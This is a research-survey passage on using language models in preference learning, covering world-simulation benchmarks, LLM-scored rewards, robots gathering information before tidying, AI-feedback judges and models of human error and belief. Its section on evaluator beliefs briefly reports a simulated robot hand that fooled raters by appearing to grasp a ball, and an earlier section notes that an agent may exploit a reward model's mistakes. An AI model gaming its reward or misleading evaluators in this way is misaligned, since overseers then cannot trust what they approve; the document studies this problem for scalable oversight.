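Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested prediction separately from judgement. They drew 2,954 test cases from text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received a full description of the objects in a game and an action, and had to describe the objects as they would be afterwards. In one game, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The direct effect is that the sink is on, and the environment then fills the cup with water.

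| Change GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy with the game's rules | Best accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Further change made by the environment | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| The whole step at once | 59.9% | 54.1% |

The figures for whole steps are higher than those for further changes because many steps have only a direct effect. GPT-4's accuracy was as high as 94% when the environment changed nothing further, so it would have scored much higher on a test made up mostly of such steps.

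Further changes matter a great deal in preference learning because people may object only to an action's later effects, such as a floor flooded by a tap left running for an hour. The last column is also the closest to what a preference learner needs, because GPT-4 had to supply the rules from its own knowledge. Part of the drop may come from arbitrary conventions in the games, which can't be inferred from general knowledge.

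Four of the researchers tried a sample of the task and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. But Wang and colleagues took the sample from five games on which GPT-4 did especially badly, and chose cases so that GPT-4 would fail about half of them. They also point out that errors accumulate. A simulator that is right 59.9% of the time at each step would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time.

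Newer models are better at predicting what actions lead to, but they need examples or training to do it well. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the game's exact next response 64.7% of the time, and 77.0% after seeing three examples. GPT-5 improved from 35.1% to 67.1%. Three examples can't teach a model much about houses, so many of GPT-5's first errors were probably about how the game words its responses. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded games. This shows that a model can learn one structured environment almost perfectly, but it is little evidence of what the model had learned from ordinary text. In a simulated online shop, which is more open-ended, the same training produced only 79% accuracy.

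Training may also help least where prediction is hardest. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that, on the games from Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 34.7% when the game's state stayed the same, but by only 8.9% when it changed.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in simulations of software tools. Each of seven models received a system's current contents, a command, and the code that carries it out. When the command changed nothing, every model predicted the resulting contents correctly at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 22% of the time when the command made one or two changes, 8.5% for three to six, and 4% for seven to twelve. However, the scoring is strict, and some commands use information that a model may have no way to work out, such as the current time.

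*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a grid of about 250 cells, a list of events and every rule, and asks it to output the whole final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. If each event had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, only 4% of grids would be correct after 64 events, so accumulated errors are enough to explain the decline. The table gives accuracy by type of change, averaged over lists of 8, 16, 32 and 64 events.

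| Type of change | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a connected region a new value | 82% | 59% |
| Packing everything to one side and merging equal neighbours | 66% | 30% |
| Moving objects until something blocks them | 43% | 32% |
| Replacing one value with another near a point | 39% | 28% |
| Reflecting the contents of a box | 30% | 15% |
| Recalculating cells near a point from their neighbours | 25% | 18% |
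| Recalculating cells connected to a point from their neighbours | 25% | 16% |
| Growing or eroding the edge of a region | 18% | 11% |

Growth at an edge is the hardest type. It resembles a spill spreading across a floor, because each step depends on exactly where the previous one ended. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids after 16 events had at most five wrong cells. Whether that is good enough for a household robot depends on whether any of those cells contains something breakable, such as a vase.

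*Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 predicted the results of single moves in simple text gridworlds with 96% to 100% accuracy. Physical settings are much more complex. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, describes a benchmark called ENACT on which leading models scored near chance at predicting several steps ahead in such settings, while people remained highly accurate.

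For a preference learner, these results favour short predictions that the system can check against what happens. The language model can also write the rules as a program, which a computer can run for as many steps as needed without bookkeeping errors. The survey describes a system of this kind that matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested. The program still has to contain the right rules. If the rules omit rust, for example, the simulation will never predict that a pan will rust.

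The survey also describes software agents that separate prediction from judgement. In one, a language model describes what each possible action would change on a web page, and a separate function scores the descriptions. A designer can check the descriptions against the real page and the scores against what people say they want.

### From verdicts to rewards

Once a system has a description of what will happen, it needs a number for how acceptable that would be. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), a language model labels each course of events as good or bad, which gives a reward with only two levels.

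Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, asked GPT-3.5 to score actions from −10 to 10. An agent in a small gridworld had to pick up a key and reach a door, which earned it 100 points. A vase stood on the shortest path, and GPT-3.5 scored "breaking a vase" at −3. The trained agent never hit the vase with this penalty, compared with 215 times in 300 test runs without it. To break fewer vases during training, the agent also avoided squares with a negative score, with a probability proportional to the penalty.

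The vase experiment tests only GPT-3.5's judgement, not its ability to predict consequences, because the designer had specified that entering the square breaks the vase. In the island gridworld described earlier, by contrast, GPT-3 had to work out for itself that water is bad for a robot that isn't waterproof.

A more interesting test varied whether the prompt placed the agent in public or in private. In public, the trained agent avoided showering and changing its clothes but still ate a hamburger. In private, it did all three. Wang also collected scores from 15 people, and GPT-3.5's scores were close to theirs except for eating in public. GPT-3.5 had assumed a restaurant, while some of the people had thought of public transport. The scores may therefore have differed only because of where the meal was taking place, and not because of different standards of manners, but a single score isn't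 enough to tell.

Adding up scores for separate events causes a more serious problem. In another gridworld, one path to the door required killing a person and the other required breaking ten vases. GPT-3.5 scored the killing at −10, the lowest score allowed, and each broken vase at −3, so the agent lost 10 points on the first path and 30 on the second. Even four broken vases would lower the total more than a killing. Reaching the door earned 100 points, so an agent that could reach it only by killing the person would still gain about 90 points by doing so.

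GPT-3.5 chose the broken vases when prompted to compare the two outcomes as wholes. Training used such comparisons to raise the value of the actions in the preferred run, and by the end the agent no longer killed the person. But it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed, because in the reported results the agent was already breaking ten vases in almost every run when the comparisons began, even though the summed scores favoured killing the person.

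*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of short captions describing moments in the dungeon game NetHack, then fitted a reward function to the model's choices, much as a preference learner fits one to a person's choices. An agent trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained to maximise the score. The captions described what had already happened in the game, so here too the language model judged outcomes rather than predicting them.

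Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, also turned a language model's comparisons into numbers, but they limited what those numbers could do. They used potential-based shaping, the remedy Choi and colleagues mention for agents that linger, and fitted the potential $\phi(s)$ of each state to the comparisons. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, the extra reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is $\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

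$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)=-\phi(s_0),$$

because every term except the first cancels. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the best behaviour stays the same however bad the language model's comparisons are. Zhang and colleagues report that agents learned considerably faster in two families of simulated worlds.

This method suits a designer who trusts the task's own reward and wants the language model only to speed up learning. It cannot prevent side effects that the task's reward ignores. If breaking a vase lowers the potential, the agent loses points at that moment but regains them later because the changes in potential cancel out, so the shortest path, which goes through the vase, is still the best one. To protect the vase, the designer needs a reward that can change which behaviour is best. The language model's mistakes can then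 also change which behaviour is best, and a trained agent may learn to exploit them.

### Looking again before deciding

Objects in a real room don't come with labels describing what will happen to them. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot tidying a desk with a model car on it. The robot should put the car away if it is a toddler's toy, but leave it alone if someone has carefully built it out of Lego. A language model may have learned both rules, but it cannot choose between them from a description that contains only the words "toy car". A better description may not help either, because a bag may be hiding most of the car.

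The robot starts with a list of the objects on the desk. For each object, GPT-4 writes a question whose answer would affect how a person would want it tidied, such as whether a car is made of Lego. GPT-4 then chooses whether the robot should photograph the object from the front, back, left, right or top. A vision model answers the question from the new photograph, and the robot adds the answer to its notes. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 decides what to do with the object.

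To test the method, Kwon and colleagues collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 real desks, counters and tables. GPT-4 chose among five ways to tidy each object, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the most popular answer among five people. The table shows how much more accurate the full method was than simpler versions, averaged over runs in which a vision model answered GPT-4's questions and runs in which a person did.

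| Simpler version | Advantage of the full method | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| No questions and no new photographs | 27.7% | Yes |
| Questions answered from the original photograph | 6% | No |
| New photographs, but questions unrelated to tidying | 5% | No |

Gathering more information clearly helped, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from moving the camera and how much from asking relevant questions. In a separate check, people could answer 35.5% more of GPT-4's questions from the close-ups it chose than from the original photograph, which is evidence that moving the camera helped.

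The options also made the judgement easier than it would be in a real home, because each one paired a possible condition of the object with a suitable action. For a cup, one option was that it had dried residue inside and the robot should wash it, and another was that it held a drink and the robot should put it on a coaster. Once GPT-4 had identified the cup's condition, choosing the action required little further judgement, so the benchmark mainly tests the ability to find the relevant fact.

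The vision model, InstructBLIP, was the weakest part. One version answered 52% of the questions correctly from the original photograph and 56% from the angles GPT-4 had chosen. An unreliable answer may be useless. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the car is a careful Lego model. Putting away a toy is worth +1, taking apart the Lego model −10, and leaving the car alone 0. Without looking, the robot should leave the car, because putting it away is worth −2.3 on average. A perfectly reliable answer would raise the expected value from 0 to 0.7. But if the vision model is equally reliable for toys and Lego models, it has to be right more than 81% of the time before the robot should act on the answer "toy". At 56%, the robot should leave the car whatever the vision model reports, so looking takes time without changing what the robot does.

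With a real robot arm and 11 objects, the full method beat the simpler versions by 13.5% to 18%, which is only three or four more correct decisions out of 22 across the two sources of answers. The researchers had also told the robot where each object was. When a person answered GPT-4's questions, the method did as well as a person making the decisions.

Even people who could see every photograph often disagreed with the majority answer. The five people who chose the correct options agreed only 67% of the time on average, partly because they had different ideas of what counts as dirty. One person would leave a slightly dusty keyboard alone while another would clean it, and a close-up can't show how much dust the owner will tolerate.

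Kwon and colleagues took eight cases in which GPT-4 and a person had made the same mistake, and added a sentence about the owner's preferences to the prompt. They used one case to adjust the wording, and accuracy on the other seven improved by 86%. The sentences came from a participant explaining the disagreement with the majority answer, so they nearly gave away the answer. A robot would have to get such sentences from its owner.

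### When the judge lacks the facts

Chatbot developers sometimes replace human raters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, a method called AI feedback. Like a robot that judges a desk from a poor photograph, the model may not have the information it needs. If it lacks the knowledge to identify the true answer, its choice has to depend on something else.

Suppose a judge has learned the relevant fact in 60% of comparisons and picks the more detailed answer in the rest. If the more detailed answer is right in half of those, the judge's overall accuracy is 80%. But if people or models tend to invent details when they lack the answer, the more detailed answer may be right in only 30% of them, and the judge's accuracy falls to 72%. Asking the same judge again would not help, since it would make the same choice. A preference learner trained on these verdicts would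 learn to predict that people prefer more detailed answers, even when the details are false.

In the software experiments, when a command made one or two changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the system's reply correctly in 80% of cases but the system's new contents in only 22%. So in at least 58% of cases the predicted reply was right and the predicted contents were wrong, though some of these errors may involve details the model couldn't have known, such as clock times. A judge who saw only the replies would have approved all of these predictions. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by running the real code and comparing its results with the predictions.

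When software can't do the comparison, a developer can give the judge a reference answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) did this for a model trained to simulate seven kinds of software environment. The judge graded each simulated response against the real system's response, so it did not have to know in advance what the system would do. By this measure, the new model did better than existing leading models, though its own developers built the benchmark. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* warns that many simulated users have been graded only by other language models, without such a reference, so a higher score may mean that the simulation has become more like the grader rather than more like real people.

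A reference answer is available only when someone already knows the truth. The closest equivalent for the robot at the desk was a person who answered GPT-4's questions in place of the vision model. GPT-4 still made the decision, and its accuracy came about 5% closer to that of a person making the same choices. This is fairly direct evidence that better information improves a language model's decisions, at least when it is clear from the options how to use that information.

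Having the facts in the prompt is not always enough. The story about the sea bream mentioned the week without electricity from the beginning. After two more questions, the second about whether the fish was edible, Gemini concluded that it should be thrown away. ChatGPT listed the factors that make refrozen fish unsafe but did not conclude that they applied to this fish. It already had the two facts it needed to connect, and a reference document on food safety would have repeated one of them.

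None of these experiments gave the judge a search engine. The examples suggest that the judge could use one to look up general facts, such as whether dishwashers damage cast iron or how long fish keeps after it thaws, but not the details of a particular situation, such as whether a freezer lost power, whether the car on the desk is made of Lego, or how much dust its owner will put up with.

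## What the person knew, could do and got wrong

People also act without all the facts, and a preference learner that overlooks this will mistake their errors for preferences. Suppose an airline charges £4 to choose a seat, and a traveller pays. She may want a particular seat, but the website may also have ticked the box in advance so that she paid without noticing, or the airline may have sold out of tickets without the charge. If a learner assumes that she knew about the charge and could have avoided it, it will conclude that she wanted a particular seat, and it may keep paying for a choice she doesn't care about.

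To keep the other explanations open, the learner can treat them as hidden variables and sum over them:

$$P(r\mid c)\;\propto\;P(r)\sum_{b,\,C,\,k}P(b,C,k\mid r)\;P(c\mid r,b,C,k).$$

As before, $b$ is what she believes and $C$ is the set of options she really has. The new variable $k$ is how she decides, including her typical errors. A plain Boltzmann model represents every kind of error with the single number $\beta$. With $k$, the learner can also represent a specific error, such as overlooking a ticked box.

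### One payment and three human models

Suppose 10% of travellers value choosing a seat at £8 and the rest value it at nothing. Choosing a seat costs £4, so paying for it leaves the first group £4 better off and the second £4 worse off. If travellers are Boltzmann-rational, seeing a traveller pay once multiplies the odds that they are in the first group by $e^{4\beta}$.

| Human model | Chance that she wants to choose, after one payment | After five payments |
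|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$, so people who don't care pay 2% of the time | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| $\beta=0.25$, so people who don't care pay 27% of the time | 23% | 94% |
| $\beta=1$, but 40% of travellers never notice a ticked box | 21% | 21% |

After one payment, the level of rationality the learner assumes determines whether it puts the probability that she wants to choose her seat above or below 50%. With more data, the first two learners' estimates converge because random mistakes average out. The third learner's estimate stays at 21%, because someone who never notices the box is as likely to pay on all five bookings as on one. It would learn more from one booking on a website that leaves the box empty. If the airline sold no tickets without the charge, her payments would be no evidence of what she wants, and the probability would stay at 10%.

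The 40% figure is a fact about people that a language model might supply. To supply it, the model has to predict what people actually do, including their mistakes.

### Predicted people and real people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested such predictions on choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a public dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They gave the models the outcomes and their probabilities and asked which gamble a participant would choose. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table compares the models' predictions with people's choices and with the option that has the higher expected value (the average payout over many plays).

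| Model | Correlation with people, immediate | Correlation with people, reasoning | Correlation with expected value, immediate | Correlation with expected value, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

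People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When the models reasoned before answering, all five predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers suggested that it often treated people as rational but in other cases ignored the probabilities completely. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to the human choices than its predictions for people.

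Reasoning slightly improved GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people, but its average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. In a check on 1,000 decisions, the models gave the same answer every time after reasoning, so in effect they predicted that everyone would choose alike. This is especially harmful in preference learning. If a model predicts that travellers who are indifferent to seats will never pay for one, a system that relies on this prediction will treat a single payment as proof that the traveller cares.

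The wording of the question seems to explain only a little of this. When asked what one participant will choose, a good forecaster names the majority choice, even if 40% of people choose otherwise. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and the correlations with expected value fell only slightly.

Their second experiment was about inferring preferences from choices. If someone takes candy X when she could have had candies A and B together, she probably likes X more than someone who was offered only X. In an earlier study by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare every pair of choices and built rankings from the results. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for candies and 0.87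 when electric shocks replaced the candies. Without reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

People's rankings for candies correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian learner that assumes noisy but rational choice. So people treat others as more rational than they are, and GPT-4o reproduces this error. The error is hard to catch because a rater who checks a language model's account of why the traveller paid will tend to approve the account that treats her as rational. Benchmarks such as *MotiveBench*, which score agreement with human judgement, also fail to detect it.

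Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match how people behave and one to match how they expect others to behave. The likelihood in Bayes' rule should come from the first. The second can help predict how an observer would explain someone's choice, but the observer may be wrong about what that person wants.

### Does the bias persist in newer models?

Most of the later evidence concerns what language models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected payoff at 0.86 to 1. No leading model, whether a reasoning model or not, had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. Comparisons between versions of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is the main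 cause of this gap. The test exaggerates the gap somewhat because it used variations on only three pairs of gambles, which probably made people more likely to depart from expected payoff.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows the same pattern in other recent models. GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option and 3% of those that had a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% and 11%, while the older GPT-4o-mini took 83% and 54%.

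These results don't settle whether the bias in predictions persists. An economist who never buys lottery tickets can still predict that other people will. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, however, choices and predictions were similar. GPT-4o's choices were about as rational when it played a participant as when it predicted one. It is therefore reasonable to expect the bias in newer reasoning models' predictions, but a direct test would have to ask them what people choose.

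When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, every leading model chose more like people, and the conversational models changed a great deal. Everyday decisions seldom come with stated probabilities, so tests with explicit gambles may overstate the problem for a model that learns preferences from someone's shopping.

Older models show a different trend. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to preference questions became more human-like as models became more advanced, while answers to belief questions were often rational. But the study's four advanced models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, so its results don't cover the reasoning models that came later.

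"Too rational" is also a poor description of how models play games against others. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, but one study found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) includes that study in its survey, but proposes that language models retrieve the textbook solution, while people's choices equal that solution plus a correction for limited thinking. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models exaggerated human habits in repeated versions of the game. Wording that suggested future rounds made them more cooperative even when the chance of another round was zero.

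Shopping choices are closer to what most preference learners observe. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models chose the expensive product more than twice as often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it described the purchase as routine. People's choices shift in the same direction.

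Sun and colleagues tested language models against the theory that people who see a purchase as a treat become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, close to the 25% expected from two independent coin flips. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped. A preference learner could therefore get the direction of a shopper's choice right and still be wrong about how much extra she would pay for better jam. Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the human pattern comes from theory and earlier experiments.

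### Training on what people did

One remedy is to train a language model on records of human behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers did this with the same dataset of gambles, and the resulting model predicted people's choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models.

*Centaur* (2024) extended the approach to 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of these experiments. They report that Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did, and that it generalised to new cover stories, modified task structures and new domains.

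Predicting a left-out participant is the easiest of these tests. The training data contain, on average, more than 300 other people's choices from each experiment, so a model can do well by learning what people usually do in that experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers cannot tell a model of human thinking from one that has learned a dataset's peculiarities unless they look closely at how the training data were built. The tests on new domains are better evidence, but those domains are still experiments. A shopper doesn't receive written instructions, a fixed list of options and a payoff for each. A preference learner would mostly use Centaur outside its training conditions, where good laboratory results give little assurance.

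Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur outperformed the specialised models but object that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that its developers originally claimed to have the first unified model of human cognition, but softened this when they published. Their objection matters more for preference learning than for forecasting, because Centaur predicts what people do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even perfect predictions of behaviour don't reveal what people want.

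Experiments have one advantage here because the researchers often set the rewards. If a participant earns points for choosing well, a designer can assume that she wants points and count any shortfall as error. The designer could then use the pattern of errors as a planner when inferring what other people want. The assumption that participants want the points is normative. It seems fairly safe for a paid experiment, though a participant who is bored and wants to go home will still appear to be bad at the task.

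Other researchers have tried to predict the results of whole experiments. Teo cites Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on responses from past social-science experiments. The fine-tuned model's answers matched the distribution of human responses 36% better than the original model's and 15% better than GPT-4o's.

A model can also predict an experiment's main finding but get its size wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models replaced participants in experiments on business decisions. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand. A number $\alpha$ measures how strongly a forecaster reacts to the latest error, where 0 means ignoring the error and 1 means adjusting the forecast by the full error.

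| Market | Best $\alpha$ | People's $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The models reproduced the human pattern of reacting too much in stable markets and too little in unstable ones, but they reacted less than people in both. This made them more rational than people in the stable market and less rational in the unstable one. The study found overall that models acting alone came closer to the best decision than people did, but the forecasting results look more like a general tendency toward weaker reactions. A preference learner that corrected for this by making every prediction less rational would fix its predictions for the stable market but might worsen those for the unstable one.

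### Proposing goals and beliefs

A language model can also help with the inference even if it predicts behaviour poorly. In Bayesian inverse planning, an algorithm considers possible combinations of goals and beliefs, works out what a person with each combination would do, and gives more weight to those that predict the observed person's actions. Programmers used to list these combinations by hand. A language model can propose them from a description of the scene, including some with misunderstandings that a programmer might not think of, and estimate how common each one is. A separate planner, a model trained on behaviour, or the language model itself then estimates the probability of each action given those goals and beliefs.

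Suppose the traveller pays the £4 and the website shows her a seat map. The language model generates three explanations, with the same prior probabilities as in the earlier example. The last two columns show the updated probabilities after each of two possible next actions, assuming that 5% of people who want a particular seat close the map without choosing one, compared with 80% of the others.

| Explanation | Before she pays | After she pays | She then closes the map | She then picks a seat |
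|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to choose her seat | 10% | 21% | 2% | 56% |
| Doesn't care, missed the ticked box | 36% | 77% | 96% | 43% |
| Doesn't care, saw the box | 54% | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Closing the map makes no sense for someone who has just paid £4 to use it, unless she didn't know she had paid. A learner using Bayes' rule can reach that conclusion only if it is already on its list of possible explanations. Without it, the learner would put the probability that she wants to choose her seat at 91% after she pays, and still at 39% after she closes the map. The language model should therefore probably suggest too many explanations rather than too few.

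The designer could ask a language model directly what she wants and get an answer in one step. That answer might be correct, but the designer couldn't see whether it accounted for the ticked box, what rate of that mistake it assumed, or how much the closed map had changed it. Inverse planning makes each of these a separate number. If a survey shows that 20% of travellers miss the box rather than 40%, the designer can change that number and rerun the calculation. In Gelpí and colleagues' restaurant experiment, GPT-4o was far better at judging single steps than at naming a preference, which suggests that dividing the problem into steps can also improve accuracy.

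Inverse planning doesn't remove excess rationality by itself. If the language model also estimates how likely each action is, and puts the share of travellers who miss the box at 2%, the calculation will treat the first payment as strong evidence of a preference. Inverse planning does let the designer take those estimates from another source, such as booking records or a model trained on human choices, and still use the language model to propose explanations.

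### What the evaluator thought she saw

A single camera angle can mislead people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. In one early experiment, some evaluators approved when a simulated robot hand looked as if it was grasping a ball but was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the approval as a judgement of what the evaluators believed had happened. The approval then correctly shows that they wanted the robot to grasp the ball.

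In their model, an evaluator judges behaviour by its features. Let $R_j$ be how much she likes feature $j$, $\lambda_j(\xi)$ how strongly that feature is really present in a course of events $\xi$, and $\epsilon_j(o)$ how strongly she believes it is present after observing $o$. Her rating and the true value are

$$\text{rating}(o)=\sum_j \epsilon_j(o)\,R_j,\qquad \text{value}(\xi)=\sum_j \lambda_j(\xi)\,R_j.$$

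A learner that knows the person's beliefs can solve the first equation for the weights $R_j$ and use them in the second. In one example, a child, Alice, rates four stories. A story with rule-breaking and a moral gets −3, one with non-linear storytelling and a moral gets 1, and one with scariness and a moral gets 0. The fourth, with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, gets 4. Solving the four resulting equations gives weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

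The method fails when some feature never enters the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who rates pieces of code and doesn't notice a security flaw in one of them. If she notices no flaw in the others either, her ratings would be the same whether she hates security flaws or loves them. A learner could then infer a reward function that favours flawed code.

It still helps to model the person's beliefs. Suppose working code is worth 3 to her and a security flaw is worth −5. She rates the flawed code 3 because she sees only that it works. The learner can infer the value of working code from her other ratings.

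| What the learner assumes | Inferred value of a flaw | After she also rates code with a flaw she notices |
|---|---|---|
| She notices every flaw | 0 | −2.5 |
| She missed the first flaw | Unknown | −5 |

In the first row, the learner infers that she doesn't mind security flaws. In the second, its estimate reflects the lack of evidence so far, and one piece of code with an obvious flaw is enough for it to find the right value. She rates that code −2. The first learner can reconcile this with her earlier rating of 3 only by splitting the difference, here by least squares. The second learner can learn what she values despite her mistakes, provided it correctly models which mistakes she makes.

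General knowledge can fill some of the remaining gaps. In another example from Lang and Forré, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't always tell which row the hand is in. If the learner allows every arrangement of hand and button to have its own value, her ratings leave the reward undetermined. But her ratings determine the reward completely if the learner is given the facts that rotating or mirroring the whole scene wouldn't matter to her and that only presses can earn reward. A language model could plausibly supply such facts.

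Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that the learner doesn't need an exact model. It can use a broader one that can represent every combination of values and ratings the true model allows, as long as the ratings still determine the values. They propose building this broader model from a foundation model, a large pretrained model such as a language model, whose internal representations would describe both what happened and what the evaluator believed. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which find human concepts in a language model's internal activity through a linear mapping, the kind of translation their theorem requires.

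Lang and Forré offer the proposal as a starting point for experiments. The hardest part may be representing what an evaluator misses. A language model that reads the code may detect the security flaw, but it must still predict that a tired reviewer with two minutes will miss it. GPT-4o predicted that gamblers would be unrealistically careful. If the model makes the same mistake about reviewers, the learner is back to the case in the first row of the table. A designer could check the predictions by asking some reviewers to write down what they think the code does before they rate it.

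## What people commonly want, and what to ask this one

A learner with a good model of someone's beliefs and mistakes still needs a prior over what that person might want. For example, new customers expect a sensible dinner from a meal-delivery service before it knows anything about them. A language model can supply a starting guess about what customers usually want, which the service can then revise using each customer's orders and answers.

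### From the average customer to a particular one

Suppose customers choose a vegetarian dinner 20% of the time, and the service wants to predict what a new customer will choose. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior affects the prediction as much as $a+b$ earlier dinners would, $a$ of them vegetarian. After $n$ real dinners, $v$ of them vegetarian, the predicted chance that the next one will be vegetarian is

$$\frac{a+v}{a+b+n}.$$

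Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) both have the correct average of 20%. The table shows how the estimates from four priors change when a customer orders a vegetarian dinner every time.

| Prior | Prediction at the start | After 3 dinners | Dinners until the prediction passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 80% | 1 |
| Cautious, Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 38% | 7 |
| Confident, Beta(20, 80) | 20% | 22% | 61 |
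| Two groups | 20% | 92% | 2 |

The confident prior has the right average but understates how much customers differ. It implies that about 95% of them have a rate between 13% and 28%, so the service needs two months of dinners to learn that this customer is an exception. With the uninformed prior, the service adapts at once, but its initial predictions are wrong for most customers.

The last prior assumes that 8% of customers are vegetarians, who order vegetarian dinners 95% of the time, and that everyone else does so 13.5% of the time. The average is still 20%. Two dinners are enough here because few other customers order vegetarian food twice in a row. A language model may therefore give the correct average but a poor prior, because the prior must also describe how people vary and whether they fall into groups.

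### How much a language model's prior is worth

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested elicited priors on seven public datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. The weights in a Boltzmann choice model have no natural units, so a language model has nothing to base a number on. Arcanjo and colleagues asked about money instead, for example how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is $v$ francs and each franc of cost lowers the value of a trip by $c$, the weight on each minute of travel is

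$$w_{\text{time}}=-c\,\frac{v}{60}.$$

A Bayesian learner then revised the weights as each person's choices came in. Before any choices came in, predictions from the elicited prior were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the elicited prior with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it performed about as well as a prior fitted to between six and forty people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six people on every dataset but one. A company that can survey a few dozen customers should probably do that instead. The datasets are public, so the language model may have learned from published analyses of them, which would make its prior look better than it would for a new product.

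The model's stated uncertainty was much less useful than its best guesses. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the learner could learn properly. The number of observations a normal prior counts for is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior 16 times too narrow counts for 256 times as many observations as it should. This is a much larger error than the one in the dinner example. Repeating the question did not help, because the spread of the answers reflected randomness in the model's output rather than uncertainty about the person. Arcanjo and colleagues settled on one fixed width for all seven datasets.

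They also gave the language model a profile of each person, with details such as age, income and the purpose of the trip. On most datasets, a prior based on the task alone worked almost as well, so most of the model's useful knowledge was about the kind of choice rather than the kind of person making it.

### Whose preferences the prior describes

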